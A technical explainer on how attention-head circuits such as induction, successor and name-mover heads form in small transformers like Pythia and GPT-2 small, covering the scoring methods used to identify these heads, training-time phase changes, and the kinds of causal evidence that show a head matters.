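# How attention-head circuits form in small transformers, and what shows that they matter

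## Background: attention heads, circuits and four different causal claims

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. Its attention heads are the only parts that carry information from one position in a text to another. A model has from a handful to more than a thousand of them. Nobody designs what each head does. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them until the model predicts text well, yet researchers keep finding heads in trained models whose function can be described in one sentence. For example, one head copies whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current word, and another turns "Monday" into "Tuesday".

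Finding such a head doesn't establish how much the model's output depends on it, or whether it works alone or needs another head. It also doesn't establish whether the head was a necessary stage in the development of something else or just formed at the same time. Small models are the best place to study these questions. Here, "small" models range from two-layer networks that learn artificial sequences to language models with a few billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, also called weights, that training sets).

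### Tokens, loss and the residual stream

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000 entries. At every position, the model outputs a number called a logit for each vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the model gave probability $p$ to the actual next token, its loss at that position is $-\ln p$, measured in nats. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and one in a hundred gives 4.6 nats. A training step runs the model on a batch of text and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the average loss, which contains no term for heads or circuits.

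For the inside of the network, most later work on heads follows the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The model looks up a vector for each token, the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position which every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits. A standard layer has an attention part, consisting of several heads, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. Leaving out the MLP and some rescaling, an attention layer with heads $h$ does this to the stream $x$:

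$$x \to x + \sum_h h(x)$$

Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a head's output stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A head in layer five can read the output of a head in layer one, but heads in the same layer run in parallel and cannot read each other's output. An induction head in its usual form therefore needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and Elhage and colleagues found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers.

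### What an attention head computes

Suppose a head is working at position $i$. It computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ from the residual stream there. For every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key $k_j = W_K x_j$ and a value $v_j = W_V x_j$, where the $W$s are matrices that training has set. The dot product of the query with a key gives a score for that position, and a softmax over the scores gives attention weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. The head then averages the values with those weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

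$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij} v_j$$

The usual compact form, with queries, keys and values stacked into matrices, comes from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For example, if three positions have scaled scores of 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives them weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the head copies mostly from the first position.

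The divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the spread of the scores from growing with the dimension of the head. If the $d_k$ components of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. With the 64 dimensions per head that Vaswani and colleagues used, raw scores would have a standard deviation of 8, the softmax would put nearly all its weight on one position, and the gradients would become tiny. Dividing by 8 brings the standard deviation back to 1. The causal mask enforces the restriction to $j \le i$ by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which gives them zero weight, so the model cannot read the token it has to predict.

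Queries and keys alone determine where a head reads, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies from there, so researchers can study the two halves separately. The heads of a layer also contribute separately to its output. Vaswani and colleagues wrote that output as one matrix applied to all the heads' results laid end to end, and Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this equals a sum with one term per head. Taking one head out of a model therefore means dropping or replacing its term in the sum.

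### Three heads and what counts as a circuit

An induction head completes patterns of the form "A B … A". At the second A, it attends to B, the token that followed the first A, and raises the probability that B comes next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Because the tokens are random, statistics from the training text can't help predict B, so the head has to take it from the context.

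A successor head maps an item in an ordered series to the next item, such as "Monday" to "Tuesday" or "11" to "12". Unlike a copying head, it doesn't need the next item to appear in the prompt, because it uses an ordering stored in the model's weights.

The name-mover head comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". The name-mover head attends to "Mary" from the final position and copies it to the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, does this task. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the correct name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The correct name's logit was 3.56 higher on average, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1.

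A name-mover cannot do this alone, since something has to steer it towards Mary and away from John. Wang and colleagues traced the task to 26 heads in seven classes, including induction heads and previous-token heads. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) test a proposed circuit by running the model on the normal sentence but feeding every connection outside the circuit with activations from a corrupted version, in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still predicts "Mary", the circuit is faithful to the model's behaviour. In practice, they search for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the full model's performance. They acknowledge that no definitive method exists for checking that a circuit contains everything relevant.

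### Checkpoints and the Pythia models

A finished model contains no record of how its circuits formed, so researchers who study formation need checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at successive steps of training. They run the same test on each checkpoint and plot the result against the number of tokens the model had been trained on by then.

Most of this work uses the 16 language models released in *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). They come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has one model trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text, and one trained on a copy of the Pile without near-duplicates. The smallest models have 48 attention heads and the largest have 1,440. Each model has 154 public checkpoints: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and 143 from every thousandth step after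 that. Each step uses 2,097,152 tokens, so the full 143,000 steps use about 300 billion. Among the other model families that Biderman and colleagues compared, GPT-Neo had the next most checkpoints, with 30, and GPT-2 had only the final one.

Pythia's 154 checkpoints give limited detail about how induction heads form. Earlier work, which Tigges and colleagues confirm on Pythia, found that these heads appear at roughly 2 to 5 billion tokens. In Pythia, that is about steps 950 to 2,400, a range with only two checkpoints, at steps 1,000 and 2,000. The suite can therefore show that two things both appeared in that range, but often not which came first. Many studies also use fewer checkpoints than the suite provides. For example, *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), on how heads come to specialise in ambiguous words, used all 154 for a 14-million-parameter model and 20 for the others.

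All the Pythia models of one version were trained on the same text in the same order. This is mostly a strength, since a difference between two sizes cannot come from the data. But if a head appears at the same token count in a small model and a large one, the shared sequence of text is one possible reason. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 training runs, which bring each of five sizes to ten random starting points and also vary the data order. The runs were largely stable, with some exceptions. A smaller problem is numerical precision. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) mentions a known problem with Pythia's 16-bit training and runs the models at 32 bits in its experiments.

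Pythia also lets researchers intervene in training, because its data order and training code are public. They can return to a checkpoint, change the rest of the run and resume training. Biderman and colleagues retrained the last 7% and the last 21% of a run on text with mostly feminine pronouns, and measured gender bias fell on the benchmark they targeted.

### Two measures that share the name "in-context learning"

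Much of the interest in induction heads comes from the claim that they produce in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input without any change to its weights. Two different measures are called in-context learning, and part of the disagreement in the literature is about which one people meant.

Token-loss difference is the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. A positive value means that the extra 450 tokens of context made prediction easier. Olsson and colleagues introduced the measure with the opposite sign and called it an in-context learning score. They describe the choice of positions as somewhat arbitrary and report that other positions do not change their conclusions. In their models with more than one layer, the difference settles at about 0.4 nats, which means that the right token typically gets about one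 and a half times the probability at the 500th position that it gets at the 50th. The difference stays the same when loss falls equally at both positions, so a flat curve does not prove that the model isn't changing.

Few-shot accuracy, a narrower measure, is how often the model answers correctly when the prompt contains several worked examples of a task followed by a new case. For example, the prompt might give English words with their French translations, then a new English word. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses ten examples per prompt and averages over 19 tasks. Yin and Steinhardt also proposed the name "token-loss difference", because they found that the two measures respond to different heads. Removing induction heads mainly affects the token-loss difference, whereas few-shot accuracy depends mostly on function-vector heads, which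 carry a compact encoding of the task that the examples demonstrate.

The measures could give different results. Ordinary text often repeats names and stock phrases, so a model that copies well will predict late tokens better for that reason alone. But copying is of little use for translating a word whose translation isn't in the prompt. "Induction heads cause in-context learning" is therefore at least two claims, and evidence for one should not automatically count as evidence for the other.

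### Four claims about a head

Even when the ability is defined precisely, "this head matters" can mean several things. The table lists the four claims that the experiments on these circuits address, with the kind of comparison that tests each.

| Claim | What it asserts | What tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | A head type and an ability appear together in training, and separate runs arrive at the same head types | Scores for both across checkpoints and across runs |
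| Use | The trained model's performance relies on the head | Ablation: removing or replacing the head's output |
| Dependence in use | In the trained model, one head's contribution needs another head's output | Path patching: replacing only what one head sends to the other |
| Dependence in formation | A head or an ability would not have formed, or would have formed later, without another structure | Training again with that structure blocked, altered or supplied in advance |

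Here, "convergence" means appearing together and recurring across runs, rather than the usual machine-learning sense, in which the optimiser has settled and the loss has stopped falling. A related finding is recurrence across different models. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2, in models from 31 million to 12 billion parameters, and presents this as evidence for a weak form of universality, the hypothesis that different networks form common internal representations. Recurrence makes an accident unlikely, but it does not show what the head is for or what had to exist before it.

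None of the four claims implies the next, and a few invented cases show why. Suppose that a head with a clean copying pattern forms at step 1,000, just when the model becomes good at repeating surnames, but that a second head does the actual repeating. Take the first head out and the loss on surnames stays where it was. The head and the ability converged, and the model does not use the head for that ability. (Real ablations are harder to read than this. Wang and colleagues found backup name-movers in GPT-2 small that copy the name only when the regular name-movers are missing, so an unchanged result can also mean that a substitute stepped in.)

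A model can use a head that does not depend on any other head. This is easiest to see in the first layer, where a head may be vital to the model but has no earlier head whose output it could need.

Suppose head B in a trained model works only because head A supplies each position with the identity of the previous token. Corrupting what A sends to B then makes B fail. Suppose also that when the model is trained again from the same starting weights with A disabled throughout, a third head, C, supplies that information instead and B forms on schedule. B needed A to work in the first model, but did not need A in order to form. B may well still have needed *some* previous-token signal to form, so a claim about formation has to specify whether it concerns a particular head, a type of head or just the information that the head supplies. An experiment by Olsson and colleagues bears on the role of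 the information. They built the signal into the architecture by letting each key mix with the key of the position before it. One-layer models, which normally show little token-loss difference, then developed it.

In the reverse pattern, dependence in formation holds but use fails. Suppose head A forms early and supplies the signal from which head B first develops. Later, B comes to rely on a better source, and A's weights drift towards some other function. Removing A from the finished model now affects neither B nor the ability B supports, even though B would not have formed without A. A was a scaffold for B. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture something like this about function-vector heads, many of which behave like induction heads earlier in training. They leave the direct check, removing induction heads during training, to future work.

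Finally, two heads may share a cause. If the training text contains many numbered lists that each appear several times, it rewards both a head that copies repeated passages and a head that counts upwards. Both might form within the same few hundred steps in every run. This would be strong convergence without either head depending on the other to form. The common cause may also lie in the network itself. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility as an objection to their own main result. The model may learn early in training to chain layers together through the residual stream, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use context.

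Published arguments often combine these claims, which is reasonable if one keeps track of what the combination supports. Tigges and colleagues observe that certain heads emerge with an ability or just before it, and that the same heads contribute most to the ability in the model's circuit. They conclude that one can be "reasonably sure" the heads are responsible for the ability's emergence. This seems a fair account of how the ability arose in those runs, but neither observation shows whether it would have arisen another way if training had been unable to form those heads.

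Ablation and path patching hold the weights fixed and measure how changing a part of one trained model affects its behavior. Testing dependence in formation requires comparing the original training run with a second, altered run. For the largest Pythia model, a full rerun means training on another 300 billion tokens. A two-layer model on synthetic sequences needs little enough compute to train many times, with a different part of the circuit held in place each time.

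## What weights and attention patterns show about each head

A head's four weight matrices affect its behaviour only through two products. With the definitions of query and key filled in, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = x_i^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, x_j$$

and attending fully to position $j$ adds $W_O W_V x_j$ to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues named these two halves of a head the query-key (QK) circuit and the output-value (OV) circuit. Researchers can multiply out both from the weights without running the model on any text.

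How much the weights reveal about a head depends on the model. Without MLPs, the residual stream is a sum of embeddings and head outputs, so every path from input to output is a product of known matrices. MLPs are nonlinear, so paths through them can't be written this way. Olsson and colleagues could reverse-engineer induction heads in small attention-only models but not in models with MLPs, so they defined the heads by behaviour instead. Most claims about heads in larger models therefore rest on behavioural scores, which usually measure either where a head attends or what it outputs, but not both.

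### Induction heads: a copying half and a matching half

The copying half is the simpler one. Put the embedding matrix $W_E$ in front of the OV circuit and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ behind it:

$$M = W_U\, W_O W_V\, W_E$$

$M$ has one row and one column per vocabulary entry. The entry in row $a$, column $b$ is how much full attention to token $b$ raises the logit of token $a$. In a copying head, the large entries lie on the diagonal, where $a$ and $b$ are the same token.

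With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, so researchers summarise it by its eigenvalues. Each eigenvector is a weighted mixture of tokens that $M$ only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to the mixture raises the logits of that same mixture. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, so a head with mostly positive eigenvalues raises the logit of whatever token it attends to on average, though single tokens can be exceptions. By this test transformers have many copying heads, and Olsson and colleagues note that only some of them are induction heads. Induction heads differ from other copying heads in which positions they attend to.

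At the second A in "A B … A", the head should attend to B because A came before it. But the score above depends only on $x_i$ and $x_j$, and in a one-layer model $x_j$ contains B's embedding but no information about the token before B. No choice of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can therefore make the head prefer this B to a B that followed some other token.

A previous-token head in an earlier layer supplies the missing information. If it attends fully to the position before, and $P$ is its OV matrix, the stream at position $j$ becomes

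$$x_j = e(t_j) + P\, e(t_{j-1})$$

where $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$. The induction head's score then contains the term

$$e(t_i)^T\, W_Q^T W_K\, P\, e(t_{j-1})$$

which compares the current token with the token *before* position $j$. Training can make this term large whenever the two are the same, provided that $W_K$ reads from the directions into which $P$ writes. This is K-composition: a later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. Q-composition is the same thing with queries. The identity of the attended token itself is close to irrelevant to the matching.

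Here is the whole process on the sequence "A B C A". The attention weights are computed from illustrative scaled scores of 4 for a match and 0 everywhere else.

| Position | Token | Previous-token head adds | Match with the query "A" at position 4? | Attention from position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing (no earlier token) | no | 0.02 |
| 2 | B | "A came before" | yes | 0.95 |
| 3 | C | "B came before" | no | 0.02 |
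| 4 | A | "C came before" | no | 0.02 |

Position 1 also holds an A but gets no attention, because the relevant part of the key encodes the preceding token. About 95% of the induction head's attention goes to position 2. The head's OV circuit turns the embedding of B into a higher logit for B, and the model predicts B.

At positions 2 and 3 there is nothing to match, but attention weights must still sum to one. In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research modelled an induction head as attending to exact matches and to the first token, which can receive the attention when nothing matches. Redwood put idealised attention patterns of this kind into two-layer attention-only models and measured how much of each head's benefit to the loss remained. For the previous-token head, a pattern that always attends exactly one position back preserved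 99%. For the induction head, the simple rule preserved about 65%, and matching on the two preceding tokens instead of one raised this to about 75%. The textbook description of a previous-token head is therefore nearly complete, but about a quarter of an induction head's benefit comes from attention that neither version of the rule captures.

An induction head can also form through Q-composition instead of K-composition. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of one such mechanism, "pointer-arithmetic", in GPT-2. On "A B C A", an earlier head at position 4 attends to the first A, at position 1, and copies that position number into the residual stream. The induction head's query uses this number, shifted by one, to attend to position 2. This works only in models that add position information to the residual stream, as GPT-2 does. The earlier head finds duplicate tokens and doesn't have to attend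 to the previous token. Two induction heads can therefore behave identically on "A B C A" but depend on different earlier heads, so researchers have to check each model to establish which mechanism is present.

### Successor heads: incrementing in the output half

Pythia-1.4B continues "If this is January, the next is" with "February". When the successor head attends to "January", its OV circuit does the incrementing by raising the logit of "February".

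Gould and colleagues describe the path as

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

where $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ and $\text{MLP}_0$ is the model's first MLP. They call this the effective OV circuit. It is the matrix $M$ from above with the first MLP inserted after the embedding. One might suspect that this MLP already does the work and the head only passes the result along. To check, they used the Tuned Lens, a trained translator from intermediate states to output logits, to see what GPT-2 small and Pythia-1.4B would predict right after the first MLP. The successor came out on top less than 1% of the time. The predictions were ordinary next words, such as "time" after "first" and "morning" after "Sunday".

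The successor score uses eight series: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", ordinals from "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. For each token, the researchers run the effective OV circuit and check whether the next item gets the highest logit in its series. For example, "Monday" counts as a success if "Tuesday" gets a higher logit than every other day. Days and months wrap around, so the successor of "Sunday" is "Monday". A head's score is its share of successes, and a successor head is one that scores above one half.

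The test is lenient because "Tuesday" only has to score higher than the six other days, and could still rank below thousands of unrelated words. It also leaves out the queries and keys, so a high score shows that the head would write "Tuesday" if it attended to "Monday", but not whether it attends there in real text.

Even so, few heads score well. The best in Pythia-1.4B is L12H0 (layer 12, head 0, both counted from zero), which scores eight times as high as the runner-up. Scores cannot exceed 1, so every other head scores at most about one eighth. High scores are similarly rare in GPT-2 Large, though its best head falls below the threshold for a successor head.

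#### One index for many series

How can a single matrix increment days, months and numbers? It could contain a separate lookup table for each series. Gould and colleagues argue instead that the representation after the first MLP splits into two parts, one for the item's place in its series and one for the series:

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E(\text{February})) \approx v_2 + v_{\text{month}}$$

They trained two linear projections, constrained to sum to the identity, to separate a token's index from its series. The index part of "February" plus the series part of "first" should then behave like "second". On held-out pairs, the recombined vectors decoded to the right token every time. The method also worked on Roman numerals, which were not in the training data. Its main failures there were I, V and X, which the model apparently treated as letters of the alphabet, returning the 9th, 22nd or 24th item.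 In informal tests, combining the index part of "triangle" with the number series gave 3, and doing the same with "week" gave 7.

The results were weaker when the recombined vectors went through the successor head itself, which produced the right next item for 90% of held-out pairs but only 12.5% of the combinations with Roman numerals. Gould and colleagues suggest that their projection picks up some information about the series that affects the head's output but not the decoding. That seems plausible, but it means the evidence for a shared index in the model's representations is stronger than the evidence that this head uses exactly that index.

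#### The "mod 10" features

To examine the index's structure, they trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild a vector as a sum of a few directions ("features") from a long list, here 512. For each number token, they removed one feature at a time and noted which removal most reduced the probability of the successor. Numbers with the same last digit tended to share this most important feature. Averaged over the ten last digits, 58.5% of the numbers with a given last digit shared the same one. The feature for 2, written $f_2$, is present in "2", "32" and "172", and also in "February", "second" and "twelve". When passed through the head alone, a feature $f_i$ mostly raises the logits of numbers that end in $i+1$.

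A sparse autoencoder can produce tidy features that reflect the method more than the model, so two other checks are useful. A linear probe, a simple classifier, was trained to read the last digit from number tokens. It then identified the correct index for 94 of 102 tokens of other kinds, including months and Roman numerals. Its eight errors included Friday, Saturday, Sunday, January and December. Individual neurons in the first MLP provided similar evidence. Among the 16 that mattered most for incrementing, the most common pattern was a spike in activity at every tenth number. The same mod-10 structure also appeared in Pythia-2.8B and a separately trained medium-sized GPT-2.

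The strongest test edits the features and predicts the effect on the head's output. Take the representation of "fifth", subtract the feature for 5 and add the one for 7:

$$\text{MLP}_0(W_E(\text{fifth})) - k f_5 + k f_7$$

The factor $k$ depends on how much of $f_5$ the original vector contains. The edit should make the vector represent "seventh", and the successor head does then favour "eighth" over the other ordinals. When the new digit was larger than the old one, such edits worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months. For days and letters, editing the features did not control the head's output at all.

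Edits towards a *smaller* digit usually fail because the head has what Gould and colleagues call a greater-than bias. Given "fifth", it assigns higher logits to later ordinals than to earlier ones, even apart from the peak at "sixth". In two thirds of the downward edits on the numbers 20 to 29, the output had the last digit the edit called for but was ten too high. The mod-10 features don't produce this bias when passed through the head on their own, so the head must also use numeric information that they don't contain. Together with the failures on days and letters, this makes the mod-10 account a partial explanation, though an unusually well-tested one for a component of a real language model.

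The successor score also doesn't measure a head's other functions. On ordinary text from the Pile, L12H0 helps complete acronyms too, for example by promoting "MT" after "Microsoft Test Manager (".

### Name-movers and copy-suppression heads

A name-mover head's OV circuit copies, much like an induction head's. The copy score tests this by applying the head's OV matrix and then the unembedding to a name's early-layer representation, and counting how often the same name is among the highest logits. The successor score tests incrementing in nearly the same way, and neither calculation uses attention.

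Name-movers attend differently from induction heads. Wang and colleagues found that name-movers attend to the earlier names in the sentence. In the example with the drink, John occurs twice and Mary once, so a head that copied all three occurrences equally would favour John by two to one.

A different class, the S-inhibition heads ("S" for the subject, John), prevents this by changing the name-movers' queries, which lowers their attention to both occurrences of "John". This is Q-composition, whereas in the standard induction circuit the earlier head changes the keys. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a study of the sentences on which GPT-2 small fails, describes S-inhibition heads as suppressing the wrong answer. They do have that effect, but according to Wang and colleagues they produce it through attention, by making the name-movers attend less to "John" and therefore copy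 it less. The name-mover's own weights contain a general rule to attend to names and copy them, and the choice between the names comes from outside the head.

GPT-2 small also has heads that write in the opposite direction and make the model less confident in the name. Wang and colleagues called them negative name-movers. They belong to a broader class called copy-suppression heads, which attend to an earlier token and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads let the model hedge. Hedging could lower the model's loss. Suppose that there are only two possible names and the one the model ranks first is right nine times in ten. If the model always gives that name a probability of 0.99, its average loss is 0.47 nats, because the loss on each mistake is 4.6. If it gives the name a probability of 0.9 instead, the average falls to 0.33. A head that reduces confidence can therefore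 lower the loss if other heads tend to make the model overconfident.

### Scoring attention on repeated random tokens

Checking how a head attends on a handful of sentences doesn't scale to models with hundreds of heads. For induction, the standard tool is the prefix-matching score. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, use a common version. Draw $s$ random tokens $r_1, \dots, r_s$, and repeat them without the last one:

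$$r_1\, r_2 \dots r_s\, r_1\, r_2 \dots r_{s-1}$$

At position $s+i$, the current token is $r_i$. Its earlier occurrence was at position $i$, so an induction head should attend to position $i+1$. The score of a head is its average attention to those targets:

$$\text{PrefixMatching} = \frac{1}{s-1} \sum_{i=1}^{s-1} A_{s+i,\; i+1}$$

With $s = 4$, the sequence might be "fox lamp nine rope fox lamp nine". Three attention weights count:

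- from the second "fox" (position 5) to the first "lamp" (position 2);
- from the second "lamp" (position 6) to the first "nine" (position 3);
- from the second "nine" (position 7) to "rope" (position 4).

If a head gives these 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its score is $(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8$. A head that spreads its attention evenly over all available positions scores $(1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7)/3 \approx 0.17$. This baseline is high only because the example is short, and it drops to about 0.03 with 25 random tokens.

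A previous-token head scores zero because it attends from position 5 to position 4. A head that attends to the earlier copy of the current token also scores zero, although it misses the target by only one position. Random tokens also rule out heads that copy any earlier word that would plausibly fit next. On ordinary text, such a head could look like an induction head without matching the current token to an earlier copy.

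### What the scores miss

The prefix-matching score contains the attention weights $A$ and nothing else, so it ignores the OV circuit. A head whose OV circuit had the opposite sign would keep its score while making the repeated token *less* likely. For this reason Olsson and colleagues pair it with a copying score, which measures how strongly a head raises the logits of the tokens it attends to. In a model with 13 billion parameters, larger than the ones this report otherwise covers, they found three heads that do different jobs despite similar attention on random repeats:

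| Head | Prefix-matching score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Pattern matching | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |

The translation head has a higher prefix-matching score than the literal copier but hardly promotes the tokens it attends to. When an English sentence precedes its French and German versions, the head attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next, moving back and forth where the word order differs. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers must process its output before it affects the prediction. They still count it as an induction head. A study that selects heads by prefix matching alone would group it with the literal copier, even though the two affect the output differently.

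Intermediate scores are also a problem, because whether a head counts as an induction head then depends on the cutoff. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) measured induction scores for heads in GPT-2 small. Three induction heads scored 0.90 to 0.93. Five heads from the name-copying circuit (three name-movers and two backups), which respond to earlier patterns in the text, scored between 0.15 and 0.45. Two of these five would count as induction heads with a cutoff of 0.4, but none would with a cutoff of 0.5.

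#### A ranking that separates partners in a circuit

Adler and colleagues wanted a score that doesn't presuppose any task. They started from a head's average habits. For each pair of token types, they recorded $W_{st}$, the average attention that type $s$ pays to type $t$ when both are in the context, and for each type the average vector $\mu_t$ that the head copies from it. For a new context $X$ that ends in a token of type $s$, these averages give a prediction of what the head will write. In the simple case where no type occurs twice, it is

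$$\hat{z}_{sX} = \sum_{t \in X} \frac{W_{st}}{\sum_{t' \in X} W_{st'}}\; \mu_t$$

They call this the mean field. It depends only on which tokens are in the context, so shuffling them doesn't change it. To rank the heads, they averaged the actual and predicted outputs separately over all contexts ending in the same token type, then took one minus the cosine similarity between the two averages. A value near zero means the mean field closely predicts the direction of the head's average output. They used two million tokens of web text and covered the 1,000 most frequent token types.

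Three induction heads and the five heads from the name-copying circuit ranked in the top 20 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. That is a good result for a method that uses no information about induction or names. However, five of the top seven heads carry information about position in the text and have induction scores of 0.01 or less, so a high rank doesn't reliably identify an induction head.

The previous-token heads that feed the induction heads ended up near the bottom, as did the duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current token and feed the name-movers. Yet the induction mechanism described above cannot match anything unless some component records the previous token.

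The low rank arises because the score averages over thousands of contexts before making the comparison. In any single context, the mean field predicts a previous-token head badly, because the head puts nearly all its attention on one position and the prediction spreads it over many. These errors cancel in the average, since the average attention already encodes which words tend to precede a word such as "York" in English. A duplicate-token head is predictable for a different reason, which is that it always attends to tokens of the same type as the current one.

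Adler and colleagues propose that, in general, retrieving something from the context takes a writing stage and a reading stage. In their account, the writing stage has to apply the same rule at every position, such as "record the previous token", because it runs before the model has determined what it will need. Averages predict this kind of uniform behaviour well. Only the reading stage depends on the particular text. This explanation is attractive, but they arrived at it after seeing the ranking, and it is based on two circuits in one model. They repeated the survey on Gemma-2-2B, a Google model, and found some of the same mechanisms, but nobody has catalogued that model's heads well enough to check the result.

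They also split each head's deviation into a part from unusual attention and a part from unusual content at the attended positions. These measurements agree with the analysis of the weights. Attention contributes 0.17 and content 0.11 for the induction head L5H5, compared with 0.08 and 0.17 for the name-mover L10H0. Induction heads therefore differ mainly in which positions they attend to, and name-movers mainly in the content they read from those positions, though the name-mover L9H9 is nearly balanced at 0.12 for attention and 0.14 for content.

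The ranking is therefore useful for finding heads whose output depends on the particular text, but misleading as a measure of importance. Its top 20 omits the previous-token heads, which GPT-2 small needs for induction because the induction heads build their keys from those heads' output.

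## When the heads appear in training

The best-known evidence on when attention heads form comes from Olsson and colleagues, who tracked 34 transformers through training.

### The phase change

In the models with more than one layer, small and large alike, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from below 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. It stayed at that level for the rest of training. Prefix-matching scores showed that induction heads formed in the same window. Neither change occurred in the one-layer model. For the large models, the window covers only 1 to 2% of training.

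The change is big enough to see in the average loss. Loss normally falls more and more slowly as training goes on, but during the phase change it briefly falls faster than it did just before. This leaves a bump in the curve, the only one in these loss curves. Most new abilities don't have a visible effect on the average loss. Learning arithmetic, for example, would barely change an average over so many different tokens.

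Olsson and colleagues compared one model's predictions on the opening of a Harry Potter novel at the start and end of the window. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The model became much better at predicting "leys" in "The Dursleys", a phrase that occurs several times. It became worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. This mistake is stronger evidence of copying than the success, because a general improvement in using context wouldn't explain why "Potter" became harder to predict.

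In a broader test, Olsson and colleagues recorded models' losses on 10,000 tokens, each from a different text, at many points in training. They then reduced the losses at each point to two dimensions to trace each model's path over training. The path turned sharply during the window for every multi-layer model they plotted.

They also looked for outside causes. No scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay fell in the window, and some small models they trained on other data went through the same change. However, they located the window from the slope of the token-loss difference and then compared the other curves with it. The induction scores and the loss bump are separate measurements, so their agreement is still informative, but the window is defined using the ability it is meant to explain.

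Their most direct test of the timing was to move it. In the "smeared key" models, which mix each position's key with the previous one, head $h$ uses

$$k_j^h \to \sigma(\alpha^h)\, k_j^h + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\right) k_{j-1}^h$$

where training sets $\alpha^h$ and the function $\sigma$ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. In models with two or more layers, the jump in token-loss difference came earlier than usual. The date of the phase change therefore depends partly on how easily heads can get previous-token information. But smeared keys are available to every head, including any that use the previous token for something other than induction, so the experiment supports the mechanism more than it supports any particular set of heads.

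Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence. Taken alone, the coincidence in timing counts as "medium, correlational" for every kind of model. Their overall grades, which draw on all their arguments, are higher for small models because they could remove heads from those:

| Claim about induction heads | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some of the token-loss difference | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
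| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They had only about 15 points in time for the large models, and they acknowledge that a coincidence is less surprising with so few. They also consider the claim about "most of it" better supported for the phase change than for the end of training, because by then other mechanisms could have taken over some of the work while the total stayed at 0.4.

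### Timing inside Pythia's task circuits

A general measure like the token-loss difference can't show which ability a head contributes to. Tigges and colleagues instead compared when heads appear in Pythia with when the model learns four specific tasks. One was indirect object identification, the task with John and Mary. Another, called greater-than, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the next two digits should be above 32. The score is the total probability of 33 to 99 minus the total probability of 00 to 32. The other two were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name and making a verb agree with its subject.

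At every checkpoint, they searched for each task's circuit afresh. Corrupting the connections one at a time would have been far too slow, so they estimated the effects from gradients. If a connection carries activation $a$ on the normal prompt and $a'$ on the corrupted one, swapping them changes the loss $L$ by roughly

$$\Delta L \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial L}{\partial a}$$

This is accurate only if the loss changes almost linearly between the two values. They therefore used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between them. They kept the connections with the largest estimated effects until the circuit met their 80% criterion, and never searched beyond 5% of all connections.

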